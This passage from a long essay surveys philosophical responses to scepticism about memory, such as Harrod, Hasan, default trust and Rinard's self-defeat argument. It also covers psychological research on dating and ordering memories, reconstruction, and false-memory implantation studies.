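Harrod's argument needs a reason why a past pattern should make a present experience likely, and he could not take that reason from memory. He relied on a rule of induction that he thought could be justified without experience: the longer a pattern has lasted, the more likely it is to continue for a given time. Coburn (1960), in *A defect in Harrod's inductive justification of memory*, objected that this rule can favour false memories over true ones. Suppose you seem to remember a sound that has gone on without a break for several minutes, and you hear it now. On a rival hypothesis, your memory is wrong, and the sound has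 come in ten-minute bursts, separated by ten minutes of silence, for the last ten hours and thirty seconds, so the latest burst began thirty seconds ago. This hypothesis also predicts that you will hear the sound now, and Harrod's rule makes its prediction more secure because its pattern has lasted longer. Hearing the sound is therefore better evidence for the rival hypothesis than for the memory, and a sceptic could invent a similar rival for any other experience.

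Hasan, in *The Reliability of Memory*, replies that Harrod left out part of the evidence. You seem to remember the sound as well as hear it, and the ten-hour hypothesis does not explain why you would have a memory that fits what you hear. To use invented figures, suppose the present sound has a probability of 0.99 if the ten-hour hypothesis is true and 0.9 if the memory is true. The sound alone then favours the ten-hour hypothesis by 1.1 to 1. But suppose also that someone who had really heard several unbroken minutes would have this apparent memory half the time, while someone who had heard ten hours of bursts would have it one time in a thousand. The sound and the apparent memory together then have a probability of 0.45 if the memory is true and 0.00099 if the ten-hour hypothesis is true, so they favour the true memory by about 455 to 1.

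Hasan's own example is a chirping noise that he took for crickets and that turned out to come from frogs. The mistake doesn't matter, because his argument concerns only what he has experienced:

1. He seems to remember hearing chirping for some time, and he hears chirping now. He is aware of both at the same moment.
2. If the memory is correct, induction makes it likely that he would hear chirping now. Otherwise, chirping is only one of endlessly many experiences he could have had.
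3. The match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. The best explanation is that the memory is correct because the earlier experience produced it.
4. A process that connects memories with past experiences would also have worked if he had experienced something else. So his memories in general are likely to be correct.

To support the last step, Hasan imagines that he thinks of a number between zero and a billion, and Raymond correctly announces that it is 801,044,193. This one success is enough to suggest that Raymond can somehow read or influence his mind, and would have been right about another number too. Hasan also uses the example to answer BonJour's objection that nobody can generalise from successful cases without remembering them, since he needs only the present case.

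BonJour also doubted that anyone could judge one explanation to be the best without relying on memory. Hasan thinks this judgement is simple enough to make without it. If the memory is correct, induction accounts for the match, whereas a sceptic has to suppose some hidden cause linked separately to the memory and to the present experience. It is less clear that someone can hold the whole argument in mind at once, since it has at least four parts and Hasan cites psychological work that puts the limit of attention at about four items. He replies that an item in these studies can be a "chunk" with a complex structure of its own.

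Moon objects that a single case cannot provide much justification. If it suddenly seems to Norman the clairvoyant that the president is in New York, and the television news confirms it, Norman should not conclude that he has second sight. Hasan answers that New York is a fairly likely place to find a president, while the range of possible experiences is endless. Several things can also match at once, as when he seems to remember sitting down to type about memory and finds himself typing about memory, with the chirping still going on. He accepts that the justification may be modest, but says the important thing is to lift oneself by one's own bootstraps at all, "even by a millimeter".

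Huemer had also objected in 1999 that people do not repeat an argument like this each time they remember something. If it is enough to remember that they once proved memory reliable, he argued, then it should be enough to remember that the sun is 93 million miles away, and nobody needs the proof. Hasan agrees that remembering only that there was a proof would not be enough, but he thinks people can return to the argument itself. He compares being rational to having a home, which you still have while you are out.

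Tooley has a more basic objection to Harrod, which also threatens Hasan's view. When a slow-shutter photograph shows a blur behind a racing car, we can tell which way the car was moving only because we have learned what moving things look like in photographs. If the specious present is like this, a single image with a trail of slightly earlier positions, we need memory to read the trail as movement. If it consists instead of an image plus very recent memories, Harrod has assumed that those memories are accurate. Tooley also points out that someone lying in a quiet room with closed eyes has almost nothing to predict, yet seems to keep nearly all of her justified beliefs about the past.

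Even if the argument fits into one moment, Hasan's comparison with sceptical explanations is weaker than it looks. The frogs produced both the earlier chirping, which left the memory, and the chirping he hears now. Tooley explains such matches by a common cause in the surroundings. A designer who supplied both a memory and a matching sound would also be a common cause, and counting the links in each explanation gives no clear reason to prefer the frogs. The match is strong evidence against chance, but a woman whom a designer made five minutes ago, with memories that fitted the room she woke up in, would pass all of Harrod's tests.

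The tests can at least cover memories more than a few seconds old. Once the woman from the bakery trusts her memory over an hour or so, she can recall where the shop stood, walk there and find it. She can check memories that are years old in the same way, though this works best for things that last, since a conversation at a birthday party, for example, may leave nothing to find.

Tooley also argues against Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. Those five minutes contain a huge number of physical events with earlier physical causes, so it would be arbitrary to suppose that the events at the beginning had none. This is a reason to give the hypothesis a low prior. The argument has much less force against the hypothesis that one person had a designed origin, since her memories would have a cause like everything else.

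### Trusting memory without an argument

Many philosophers think that memory doesn't need an argument in its favour. Huemer held in 1999 that seeming to remember something can give a person a reason to believe it, whether or not she had one before. This is an instance of phenomenal conservatism, a principle he has since defended, which says that if something seems true to you, you have at least some justification for believing it unless you have a reason to doubt it. A film that showed the woman somewhere else all summer would be a reason for doubt. Without such evidence, she can believe that she worked in the bakery because she seems to remember doing so. She avoids circular reasoning because she does not infer the reliability of memory from anything.

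Epistemic conservatism holds instead that already believing something is itself some reason to go on believing it, again unless there is a reason for doubt. The difference matters because people recollect very little at any one time. While the woman is doing her tax return, nothing about the bakery seems to her to be the case, but she still believes that she worked there. Epistemic conservatism applies directly to this stored belief. Philosophers who rely on seemings have to explain what else could justify it, and Frise reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some of them count a disposition to recollect as justification too.

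Tyler Burge applied the idea of default trust to long arguments. Rinard recounts Burge's dispute with Roderick Chisholm in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*. Chisholm thought that claims about the past help justify the conclusion of a long argument, so a mathematician at line fifty of a proof relies on the claim that she proved the earlier lines. Burge held instead that she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has a positive reason to doubt it, and that its reliability is not one of her premises. If he was right, a long argument for the reliability of memory need not assume its conclusion. It would still not reassure someone who already doubted her memory, because she would have to use that memory at every step.

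A copy of the woman, made five minutes ago with all the same apparent memories, would also seem to remember working in the bakery. She would have no reason to doubt it, so phenomenal conservatism would give her exactly as much justification as the original. Epistemic conservatism would too, since she would have held the belief for as long as she had existed. Defenders of these views can accept this result, because the copy is reasonable but unlucky. However, this kind of justification cannot help either woman tell whether she is the original or the copy.

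Tooley thinks default trust is an ad hoc response to scepticism. If we believed that memory gives us knowledge because we assumed somebody could show it to be reliable, and nobody can, then we should conclude that we were wrong to think we had the knowledge, rather than decide that it never needed support. He also argues that a rule favouring every belief a person happens to have is far too generous, because untestable beliefs could become justified merely by supporting one another. He points out, too, that philosophers who trust memory directly have no principled way to say how confident anyone should be in it.

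Bayes's theorem raises a further problem. Let D be the hypothesis that a designer made you five minutes ago with exactly the apparent memories you have, M. Since D makes M certain,

P(D given M) = P(D) / P(M)

Dividing by a number smaller than 1 gives a larger number, so having the memories makes D more probable than it was before. If D starts at 1 in 1,000 and M has a probability of one half, D rises to 2 in 1,000. The memories can also make it more probable that you once worked in a bakery, because both possibilities gain probability from those on which you would remember something else. But the memories cannot be your reason for rejecting D. That reason has to lie in D's low prior probability. *Rationalist Responses to Skepticism* uses "rationalists" for philosophers who think that we have justification of this kind, independent of experience, for disbelieving sceptical hypotheses, and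 "Mooreans" for those who instead accept some apparently circular reasoning. A defender of default trust who accepts the calculation therefore also needs the kind of justification that rationalists defend.

### Evidence that the copy does not have

The woman and her copy have equal justification only if justification depends entirely on what goes on in a person's mind. Internalists think it does, and externalists deny it. According to process reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, a belief's justification depends on whether the process that formed or kept it is reliable. If the woman's memory is usually right, she is justified in believing that she worked in the bakery, even if she could never show that her memory is reliable. The copy's beliefs about her life came from a process that supplied falsehoods, so they are not justified.

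Timothy Williamson reaches a similar result by changing what counts as evidence. Rinard describes a brain in a vat whose makers can afford to keep it going for only a minute, so they give it apparent memories of a normal life. The sceptic assumes that your basic evidence about the past is limited to how the past seems to you. Since things seem the same to you and to the brain, the sceptic concludes that your evidence cannot favour either hypothesis. Williamson rejects the assumption. He holds that your evidence is everything you know, which can include facts about the past as well as facts about how it seems.

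On this view, if the original woman knows that she worked in the bakery last summer, her evidence includes that fact. She could not have worked there last summer if someone had made her five minutes ago, so her evidence rules that hypothesis out. The copy does not know that she worked there, because she did not. Her evidence includes only that she seems to remember it, which is compatible with a recent origin. She therefore has less evidence than the original, although she cannot tell that anything is missing.

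Critics find this unhelpful because each woman would describe her position in the same words. Both would say that they know about the bakery and so must have existed last summer. Someone who wonders whether she is the copy cannot find out from her evidence, since she would first need to know which evidence she has. Reliabilism has the same limitation. Frise notes that reliabilists who are neutral about whether memory is reliable may also have to suspend judgement about whether any particular memory belief is justified.

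In a passage that Rinard quotes, Williamson says that philosophical treatments of scepticism are usually "better at prevention than at cure", and that nothing he has said should convince someone who has already given up her ordinary beliefs. His view undermines an argument that nobody could know about the past, because that argument assumes that everyone's evidence is limited to appearances. But his view gives memory credibility only if memory really does provide knowledge, which is what a person testing the real-past hypothesis wants to find out.

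### Does scepticism about memory defeat itself?

Sceptics also have to remember their arguments, and BonJour used this fact to limit the consequences of scepticism about memory. Asked whether we are left with scepticism on his account of memory, he answered, "In a way, I think that we are." But he denied that this obliges us to give up any particular beliefs, because following such a policy, and knowing that we were following it, would require memory. He thought it better to see the sceptic as questioning whether we are thinkers who last through time at all.

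Hasan doubts that the damage stays within those limits, using an example from Richard Fumerton. In an imaginary culture, people settle questions by consulting an eight ball, a toy that produces answers at random. A sceptic asks the eight ball whether eight-ball reasoning is reliable, and it answers "No". The believers can fairly reply that if that answer is correct, the sceptic has no right to rely on it. They still have a problem, because their own method has produced the answer that it is unreliable, and the sceptic's inconsistency does not make it more reliable. Frise and McCain make the same point about memory. If nobody can justifiably accept scepticism about memory, this may be because no belief that depends on memory is justified.

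Rinard tries to extend the self-defeat argument. She begins with arguments too long to hold in mind at once. By the end of such an argument, a person has to rely on seeming to remember having gone through the earlier steps. Suppose Candace carefully proves a theorem and then learns that she has taken a drug that often causes false memories. She should suspend judgement about the theorem, since she can no longer trust her impression that she proved it. According to Rinard, a sceptic about the whole past is in the same position with every long argument, and so must conclude that long arguments never justify their conclusions.

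The sceptic, however, reached that conclusion through a long argument, so she now holds a belief that she thinks is irrational for her to hold. Rinard compares her to a man who believes that stock market returns will be high and invests his savings, though he is sure that his evidence does not support that belief. Rinard argues that suspending judgement about scepticism is no better, because the reasons for suspending it also form a long argument. She thinks that at least one of believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement must be rationally permissible, and concludes that we are rationally required to believe that scepticism is false.

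Rinard's argument depends on how much a human being can keep in mind. She considers a being just like us except that it could take in the whole sceptical argument at a glance, and could apparently accept the argument without undermining itself. She says we shouldn't adopt a better thinker's beliefs when doing so would make our own position incoherent. That is reasonable advice, but it leaves open the possibility that the sceptical argument is sound and that we are too limited to accept it. Rinard does not claim to have found its false premise.

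The published replies suggest that Rinard's argument has not settled the matter. Satta (2023) responded to it at length in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, and *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism* (2025) denies that scepticism can be refuted in this way. A sceptic can also avoid the argument by trusting her memories of today and doubting everything earlier. She can then follow a long sceptical argument this afternoon and remember having done so. Rinard could call it arbitrary to draw the line at this morning, since the sceptic's reasons apply to the afternoon as well. But an arbitrary view can still be consistent, and hers would be correct if a designer had made her this morning.

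Frise and McCain draw a smaller conclusion from self-defeat. If memory worked so badly that we had no beliefs, we would have no unjustified beliefs to worry about. So a sceptic who wants to worry us must grant that memory stores information and concepts well enough for us to have beliefs. Frise and McCain argue that the simplest explanation of this is that memory mostly keeps what it receives, just as the simplest explanation of a cold cauliflower is that the refrigerator works, not that it works only for cauliflower. Memory would then usually return true beliefs if it had received true ones. But psychologists have found that remembering often changes what was stored, which makes simplicity a doubtful guide here. Frise and McCain also acknowledge that their conclusion is compatible with Russell's hypothesis, on which a well-functioning memory keeps the false beliefs it started with.

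### How much credibility, and for how long

These answers to the sceptic differ in how much credibility an apparent memory has, how far back they extend, and whether a newly made copy would have the same assurance.

| Source of trust | Initial credibility | Period covered | Does a copy made five minutes ago have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions fulfilled in the present | Above chance, by more when the match was less likely | Seconds at first, then years for things that can still be checked | Yes, if her memories fit her surroundings |
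| Default trust | Some, but no definite amount | A lifetime | Yes |
| Actual reliability or known facts | As much as memory in fact deserves | A lifetime, if the memories are in fact good | No |
| Self-defeat of scepticism | No definite amount | At least the time it takes to follow an argument | Yes |

Only fulfilled predictions give a person evidence she could use to estimate how reliable her memory is. If she finds the bakery, the school and the railway station where she remembered them, she can begin to estimate how often she is right about such things, and use that estimate to work out how strongly the agreement among her memories supports them. The estimate assumes that a designer did not arrange the matches. It is also based on buildings and streets, so she has to guess whether she is equally reliable about what the manager said to her on her last day. Nobody can now check a memory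 like that, so she must either extend the estimate by analogy or trust the memory by default, without an estimate of its reliability.

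## What the order and dating of memories add

The woman who remembers the bakery also remembers roughly when she worked there, after she left school and before she moved to the city. Most people's apparent memories form a sequence like this, and the sequence contains more information than the same memories without their order. If she wrote each memory on a card and then dropped the cards, they would still describe every event, but she would lose the order of events unless she could work it out again.

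### How much an order could be worth

She remembers ten events that could sensibly have happened in only one order, such as having driving lessons, passing her test, buying a car and crashing it. Ten events can be arranged in 10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. If she lived through the events and her memory keeps their order, the probability that she remembers them in the sensible order is 1. If her memories were ordered at random, it is 1 in 3,628,800. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3,628,800, which turns odds of a million to one against a real past into odds of about 3.6 to 1 in its favour.

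This figure is a maximum, because few lives are so tightly ordered. Suppose five of the events concern driving and the other five her training as a nurse. Each group has a fixed order, but the two groups could be interleaved in any way. That allows 252 sensible orders and lowers the ratio to 14,400. Real memories also contain mistakes. If someone who had lived through the original ten events would recall them all in the right order only one time in a hundred, the ratio would be 36,288 instead of 3,628,800.

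The order of your memories doesn't favour a real past over the hypothesis that a designer copied an ordered life story into your mind. The Bayes factor is 1, because the copy would have the same order as the original.

The calculation also assumes that she has retained the order of her memories as a fact separate from their content. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people retain such facts.

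### Does memory store dates?

On the simplest theory, each memory carries a time tag. Friedman (1993), in *Memory for the time of past events*, reviewed the evidence and distinguished three kinds of information that people might use instead. Distance is how long ago an event seems to have been. Location is its place in a pattern such as the week or the school year. The third is the relative order of two events, which a person might store if the later event brought the earlier one to mind (*Development of temporal reconstructive abilities*). The 1993 review found considerable support for location and little for distance. Friedman concluded that human memory has no single, natural code for time, and that people have to construct their chronology repeatedly.

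Later work has softened this conclusion without reviving the idea that memories carry time tags. Friedman (2004), in *Time in autobiographical memory*, accepted that people have some information about how long ago events happened, their specific dates and the order of related events. *Distance- rather than location-based temporal judgments are more accurate during episodic recall* found that, in a real-world task, people judged elapsed time more accurately than they placed events at particular times. The best case for something like a time tag concerns short spans. Howard and Eichenbaum (2013), in *The Hippocampus, Time, and Memory Across Scales*, describe "time cells" in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and a background state that changes gradually over at least a few thousand seconds. That might be enough to order the events of an afternoon, but it doesn't show that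 the same mechanism could order the events of a childhood.

If people stored order whenever one event reminded them of another, they should be good at ordering related events. *The role of reminding in long-term memory for temporal order* tested this with 101 adults, who judged which of two films had come out first. Half the pairs shared a major actor, but people ordered these no more accurately than the other pairs. In a second study, 88 students were no better at ordering related classroom announcements than unrelated ones.

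Sherman and Yousif, in *An illusion of time caused by repeated experience*, recently showed people a series of 250 pictures, some more than once, and then asked them to mark on a timeline when they had first seen each one. On a scale where 1 is perfect order and 0 is no relation to the true order, the average score was only 0.23, even after the researchers excluded anyone whose answers showed no such relation. When they spread the pictures over five days, the average was 0.016, no better than chance.

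People also tended to place the first appearance of a repeated picture too early, by as much as a quarter of the timeline. When asked which of two pictures they had seen first, they chose the repeated one 78 per cent of the time, although the other had always come just before it. They may have reasoned that a picture they had seen so often must have started early, but people who reported using this strategy more did not show a larger effect.

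### Checking remembered dates against diaries

People might date events from their own lives better than pictures of objects, which are forgettable. Gert Storms, a Belgian psychologist, kept a diary for 24 years without rereading it, then had a computer show him the entries in random order with the dates removed. Storms (2024) reports in *If My Memory Serves Me Well* that he gave the exact date for 57 of 2,542 events, about 2 per cent, and was wrong by 545 days on average. He still did much better than he would have by guessing. Most of the entries came from the last eleven years, and two days picked at random from eleven years are about 1,340 days apart on average.

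He dated events in different ways. He simply knew the date of his father's death, but he dated a meeting with Jimmy Carter in New York by counting the summer holidays he could remember since that trip. He could place other events only as shortly before his family moved to the country, and for some he had no clues to the date.

In *When did this happen?*, Neusar and Rubínová (2022) found the same mixture in Czech couples. In 78 couples, one partner secretly kept a diary of the other's life for six weeks. In another 40, the partner gathered events from three to five years earlier, using emails, photographs and other records. The interviewers noted whether people knew a date at once or had to work it out.

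| | Recent events (exact day) | Events 3–5 years old (month and year) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates people worked out | 78% | 84% |
| Correct when they knew the date | 80% | 70% |
| Correct when they worked it out | 30% | 31% |

People were right more often when they could tie an event directly to a landmark, such as Easter or the start of a holiday, whose date they knew well. For recent events, they were right 79 per cent of the time when they could do this and 35 per cent otherwise. The calendar also affects which events come to mind. Kurbat, Shevell and Rips found in *A year's memories* that students recalled more events from the beginnings and ends of terms.

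The mistakes people make in dating events show how they arrive at the dates. *Temporal Knowledge and Autobiographical Memory* (Skowronski and Sedikides, 2007) reviews diary studies in which people dated 70 per cent of events exactly after a week but only about 20 per cent after ten weeks. Their errors were most often a multiple of seven days, because they remembered that something had happened on a Tuesday but not which Tuesday. They also made runs of identical errors, so that someone who dated the first day of a holiday a week too early would date the rest of it a week too early as well.

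The best-known dating error is telescoping, in which people remember an event as more recent than it was (forward telescoping) or older than it was (backward telescoping). *Since the eruption of Mt. St. Helens, has anyone beaten you up?* (Loftus and Marburger, 1983) reports five experiments with 1,694 people in which using a landmark event to mark the start of the period being asked about reduced forward telescoping.

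*Telescoping is not time compression* (1989) explains forward telescoping without assuming a bias towards recent dates. It proposes that dating errors go equally in both directions but grow with an event's age. When people report what happened in the past year, they include some older events by mistake, but they cannot include events that have not happened yet. The diary evidence fits this explanation, since Storms dated 1,289 events too early and 1,196 too late. Very early memories may be different. When Wang and Peterson (2014) asked children to date their earliest memories and repeated the question one or two years later, the children gave later dates for the same events the second time.

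Errors of this size need not change the order in which someone places events. If she misdates two events by a year each, but they happened ten years apart, she will still order them correctly. Skowronski, Ritchie and colleagues, in *Ordering Our World*, had 39 students list two events from each of 21 consecutive seasons, and some weeks later asked them which of two events had come first. The students were right 88 per cent of the time when one event was from high school and the other from college, and 80 per cent when both were from the same period. However, the researchers could check these answers only against the students' own earlier dates, so the figures measure consistency and may overstate accuracy. Burt et al. (2000), in *Ordering autobiographical experiences*, found that people were poor at ordering single events but reasonably good at ordering clusters of them.

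### When general knowledge supplies the order

In the think-aloud study *Reconstructing the times of past and future personal events*, people seldom retrieved a date directly. Most often they relied on periods of their lives and on facts about themselves, other people and the world. This kind of knowledge can produce a plausible but wrong order. Bower et al. (1979) had people read texts about routine activities with some actions out of their usual order. When recalling these texts, people tended to put the actions back where they normally belong. Psychologists call knowledge of how an activity usually goes a script.

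The woman with the dropped cards could do the same. She would put school before her first job because school normally comes first, and sort the rest of the pile the same way. The finished sequence would make sense even if she remembered nothing about the order of the events, so the fact that it makes sense is poor evidence that she remembered any of it.

We can put a limit on what the order is worth. Let s be the probability that her general knowledge would arrange the ten memories sensibly whatever order they started in. If it doesn't, randomly ordered memories still have one chance in 10! of being in the sensible order. The probability that they end up in that order is therefore

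s + (1 − s)/10!

The second term is tiny, so unless s is tiny too, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1/s. If there is an even chance that general knowledge produced the order, the order favours a real past by a factor of at most 2. If the chance is one in a hundred, the factor is at most about 100. For the factor to be even half of the original 3,628,800, s must be no more than about one in 3.6 million. Since people work out around four-fifths of their dates, s must be large for events as predictable as school and a first job.

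She uses the same general knowledge to arrange her memories and to judge whether the arrangement is sensible. So even if a mind formed by chance would have no reliable general knowledge, as one might object, its memories could still seem well ordered to it. A person who assumed that people draw their pensions before they start school would arrange her memories accordingly and notice nothing odd. Chance would still have to produce a mind with stable expectations and the ability to sort by them, which is very improbable. That improbability counts against a random origin, but we should not count it again as evidence from the order of the ten memories.

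### Orders that no script dictates

Much of life follows no script. The woman may remember that her kitchen flooded before she went to Wales, and that her brother broke his arm after the trip. She could not have worked out this order from general knowledge. But for the same reason, the order is no evidence by itself. All six possible orders of these three events make equal sense, so nothing about the remembered one needs explaining.

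The order in which a person remembers events becomes evidence when it matches other records, such as a plumber's invoice, a dated photograph and a letter from the hospital. If she remembered ten unscripted events in exactly the order that the records give, the match would favour her having retained the order over her having guessed it by a factor of 3,628,800, the number of ways to order ten events.

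Nobody needs a perfect score for such a test to be worthwhile. Suppose that a person who retains some order is right about 80 per cent of pairs, the figure for the students' events from the same period, while someone guessing is right about 50 per cent. The woman judges twenty pairs, made up of forty different events, and the records show that she got sixteen right and four wrong. The likelihood ratio is

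(0.8/0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.5)⁴ ≈ 47

If 32 out of 40 pairs were in the right order, the likelihood ratio would be about 2,200. Memory for order can therefore be wrong often and still provide strong evidence, if there are enough separate events to check. Ten days of one holiday, all dated from the day it began, count for much less than ten unconnected events.

The test also works only if the records have not already shaped the memories. Someone who looks through the family photograph album every Christmas may be remembering the order of the album. Storms avoided this by never rereading his diary, and the Czech partners avoided it by keeping their diaries secret. Neusar and Rubínová also had the partners leave out events with obvious dates, such as birthdays, and remove clues like the word "Tuesday" from a description of tennis training.

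Another person's memory is a weaker check than a dated document, because two people can make the same mistake. If the repetition effect that Sherman and Yousif found with pictures also applies to family events, a brother and sister might both place an often-repeated event too early and agree on the wrong order.

### Are records any safer than memories?

A sceptic will object that a diary, like a memory, is only a present object that seems to record the past. The objection holds for Russell's hypothesis and the designed-origin hypothesis, because the diary could be as new as the woman's memories and contain the same dates. Even an old diary wouldn't help if a designer had only just created her and had copied her memories from the person who wrote it. On the random-origin hypothesis, chance would have to produce a matching diary as well as her memories, or make her seem to see one.

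Usually, though, the woman has a more ordinary question, such as whether the flood or the trip came first. Both answers assume that the two events happened and that cameras and plumbers date things in the usual way, so the sceptic's doubt about records doesn't favour either answer. The dates on the invoice and the photograph give her a reason to prefer one, because they did not depend on what she would later remember. If her memory alone makes the odds 4 to 1 that the flood came first, and documents like these show the right order 99 times in 100, their agreement with her memory raises the odds to 396 to 1.

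## How reconstruction makes memories depend on one another

The woman remembers the name Colin both from the bakery manager's introduction and from his badge. This agreement is strong evidence only if the two memories are independent, and she may never have read the badge. If she believes that his name was Colin and that he wore a badge, she may have added the name to it when she pictured him. Her memory of the badge would then agree with her memory of the introduction even if she remembered the introduction wrongly.

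### Recall as building

Philosophers from Plato onwards often compared memory to a storehouse from which people take out what they once put in, perhaps a little worn. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists generally gave up this view during the twentieth century. They still think that memory stores information, but that people recalling something select from this information, combine it with background knowledge, and add material from their current situation. Psychologists call this process reconstruction.

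Its best-known early advocate was the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In *Remembering* (1932), he described how English readers reproduced "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story whose events seemed to them oddly connected. As they retold it over weeks and months, their versions became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, and some readers dropped the ghosts or explained them away. Bartlett concluded that people remember with the help of schemas, organised knowledge built up from past experience. When they can't recall part of a story, they fill it in with what the schema leads them to expect.

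In some models of the brain, this kind of filling-in is hard to avoid. Bernecker (2001), in *Russell on Mnemic Causation*, describes connectionist models, in which a network of simple units stores many memories in the same set of connections. To recall something, the network reconstructs a whole pattern from part of it. Bernecker compares this to reading a word with three ambiguous letters. Each letter limits what the others can be, so the reader quickly settles on one word. The three letters then fit together, but the reader has not identified each one separately.

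Overlapping patterns can also interfere with each other. In another of Bernecker's examples, someone goes upstairs to change a T-shirt for a pullover and ends up undressing completely, because a more familiar routine has taken over. After a summer of similar mornings at the bakery, details of one morning could turn up in the memory of another in much the same way.

### Judging where a thought came from

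Reconstruction would do little harm if people could always tell which details they had added. According to the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993, people use the qualities of a thought to judge whether it comes from perception, imagination or something they heard. A scene full of sights and sounds seems like something they witnessed, while a sense of effort in producing an image suggests that they imagined it. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues explain in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (2016) that people may accept an imagined detail more readily if they think a family member has vouched for the event.

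Information that arrives after an event can get into the memory too. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, although the film had shown none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said they had, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the others.

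In a later experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), people saw slides of a car at a road sign and then answered a question that mentioned either the right sign or a different one. When asked to pick out the slide they had seen, 75 per cent of those whose question mentioned the right sign chose correctly, compared with 41 per cent of those whose question mentioned the wrong one. Psychologists still disagree about whether the misleading question alters the original memory or just gives an answer to people who had not noticed the sign. Either way, two people who were asked the same misleading question could agree on a sign that was never there.

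### Childhood events that never happened

Loftus and Pickrell (1995) tested whether suggestion could produce a memory of a whole event. They gave each of 24 people four stories about their childhood. Three came from a relative, and the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the person got lost in a shopping mall at about age five. After a written questionnaire and two interviews, six people reported remembering all or part of the invented event.

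Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland. They excluded anyone whose relative thought the person might really have got lost in a shopping centre. The researchers counted 15 per cent as having a full or partial memory of the event when they filled in the questionnaire, 19 per cent at the first interview and 35 per cent at the second. One participant described a kind old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt, and found this strange because "last week I didn't remember any of this".

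Participants with false memories rated the clarity of those memories at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for memories of the real events. When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85 per cent of all participants correctly identified it.

Scoboria and colleagues reread 423 reports from eight earlier studies of this kind, applying the same criteria throughout. They classified 30 per cent as false memories and another 23 per cent as showing some acceptance of the event. The rate of false memories was 37 per cent when the researchers had encouraged people to imagine the event and 19 per cent when they had not. Imagining was also correlated with more coherent reports, at 0.38. The studies differed in other ways, so imagining may not explain the whole difference. But if imagining an event does make false memories more common and more coherent, the coherence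 of a memory is poor evidence that it is true when the person has often imagined the event.

Researchers disagree about how common implanted memories are, largely because they count different things. Murphy and colleagues' 123 participants can yield almost any answer:

| What counts as a false memory | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Researchers judge that the person remembers all or part of the event | 35% |
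| Researchers judge that the person substantially remembers the event | 8% |
| The person says they remember it | 14% |
| The person says they remember it, or believes it happened | 66% |
| Andrews and Brewin's stricter criteria | 4% |

In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews (2016) had already argued that false memories are less common than people suppose. They estimated that implantation studies produce some experience of remembering in 47 per cent of participants, but a full memory in only 15 per cent. In *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) replied that the true figure is higher and that false memories become richer and more common with each interview.

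The 4 per cent in the table comes from Andrews and Brewin's 2024 reanalysis of the Irish transcripts. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) summarises the reanalysis. The 43 people whom the researchers had classed as having false memories recalled, on average, only about one and a half of the six main details of the invented story. About half described a similar event that may really have happened to them, such as getting lost somewhere else. *Still Lost in the Mall* (Wade and colleagues, 2025) replies that because memory is reconstructive, we should expect false memories to contain pieces of real ones.

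In *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) lean towards the critics. They argue that the experiments depend on unusually strong suggestion, since the researchers give people a coherent outline that works as a schema and tell them it came from a trusted relative. They also point out that the coders in both analyses often disagreed. Agreement was as low as 0.60 in the Irish study and 0.49 in the reanalysis, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

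Some implanted memories are probably not real events moved to a different place. Wade and colleagues (2002), whose study Drouin and colleagues describe, showed 20 students a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot air balloon. By the third interview, ten reported at least a partial memory of the ride. But even where the critics are right, their explanation does not restore the value of agreement between memories as evidence. Suppose that a man really got lost on a beach, and suggestion leads him to move the experience to a shopping centre. His two memories now agree about the panic and the kind stranger because he built one out of the other.

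### How accurate is recall without suggestion?

Implantation studies show how far suggestion can mislead people, but most remembering happens without anyone trying to mislead the person. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) tested how accurately people recalled two real events, a mask-fitting procedure for hospital staff and an audio-guided art tour. Between two days and two years later, participants described everything they could remember. Of the details they reported that the researchers could verify, 93 to 95 per cent were correct, and older memories were no less accurate than recent ones.

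Diamond (2021), in *How accurate is our memory?*, reports that memory scientists and other academics who were told about the study expected lower accuracy, predicting on average that more than half of the details would be wrong. Still, 76 per cent of participants made at least one error. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people recalled at best about a quarter of the experience.

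Changes in people's accounts over time follow a similar pattern. In *Fade In, Fade Out*, Wardell, Jameson and colleagues (2023) had 178 students write about recent events from their own lives, then write about the same events again about ten weeks later. Only 43 per cent of the details in the second accounts closely matched the first. But the students seldom contradicted themselves. Most of the difference came from details that appeared in only one of the two accounts.

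These results are compatible with the implantation studies. People who describe an event freely can leave out whatever they don't remember, so most of their failures are omissions. In the Irish study, the interviewers pressed for more, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". People who try to fill a gap under pressure will tend to fill it with something that fits. Diamond limits his conclusion to recall without misinformation, leading questions or other events that are easy to confuse with the one being recalled.

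Ordinary life falls between the two kinds of experiment. Most people are not deliberately misled about their childhoods, but families retell stories and look at photographs, and many childhood events, such as summers at the seaside, are alike. The 95 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for a typical childhood memory, and we can learn little from the implantation rates about how many such memories are false.

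### Memory and the self

Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000) offered an explanation of why people's errors tend to fit their life stories. They proposed that people store knowledge about their lives at several levels. The woman knows about a long period, when she lived with her parents, and within it a more general event, the summer at the bakery. Below that are the sights and sounds of particular moments. When she remembers, she usually works down from the general to the particular, and her present goals and idea of herself affect which details she recalls and how she combines them.

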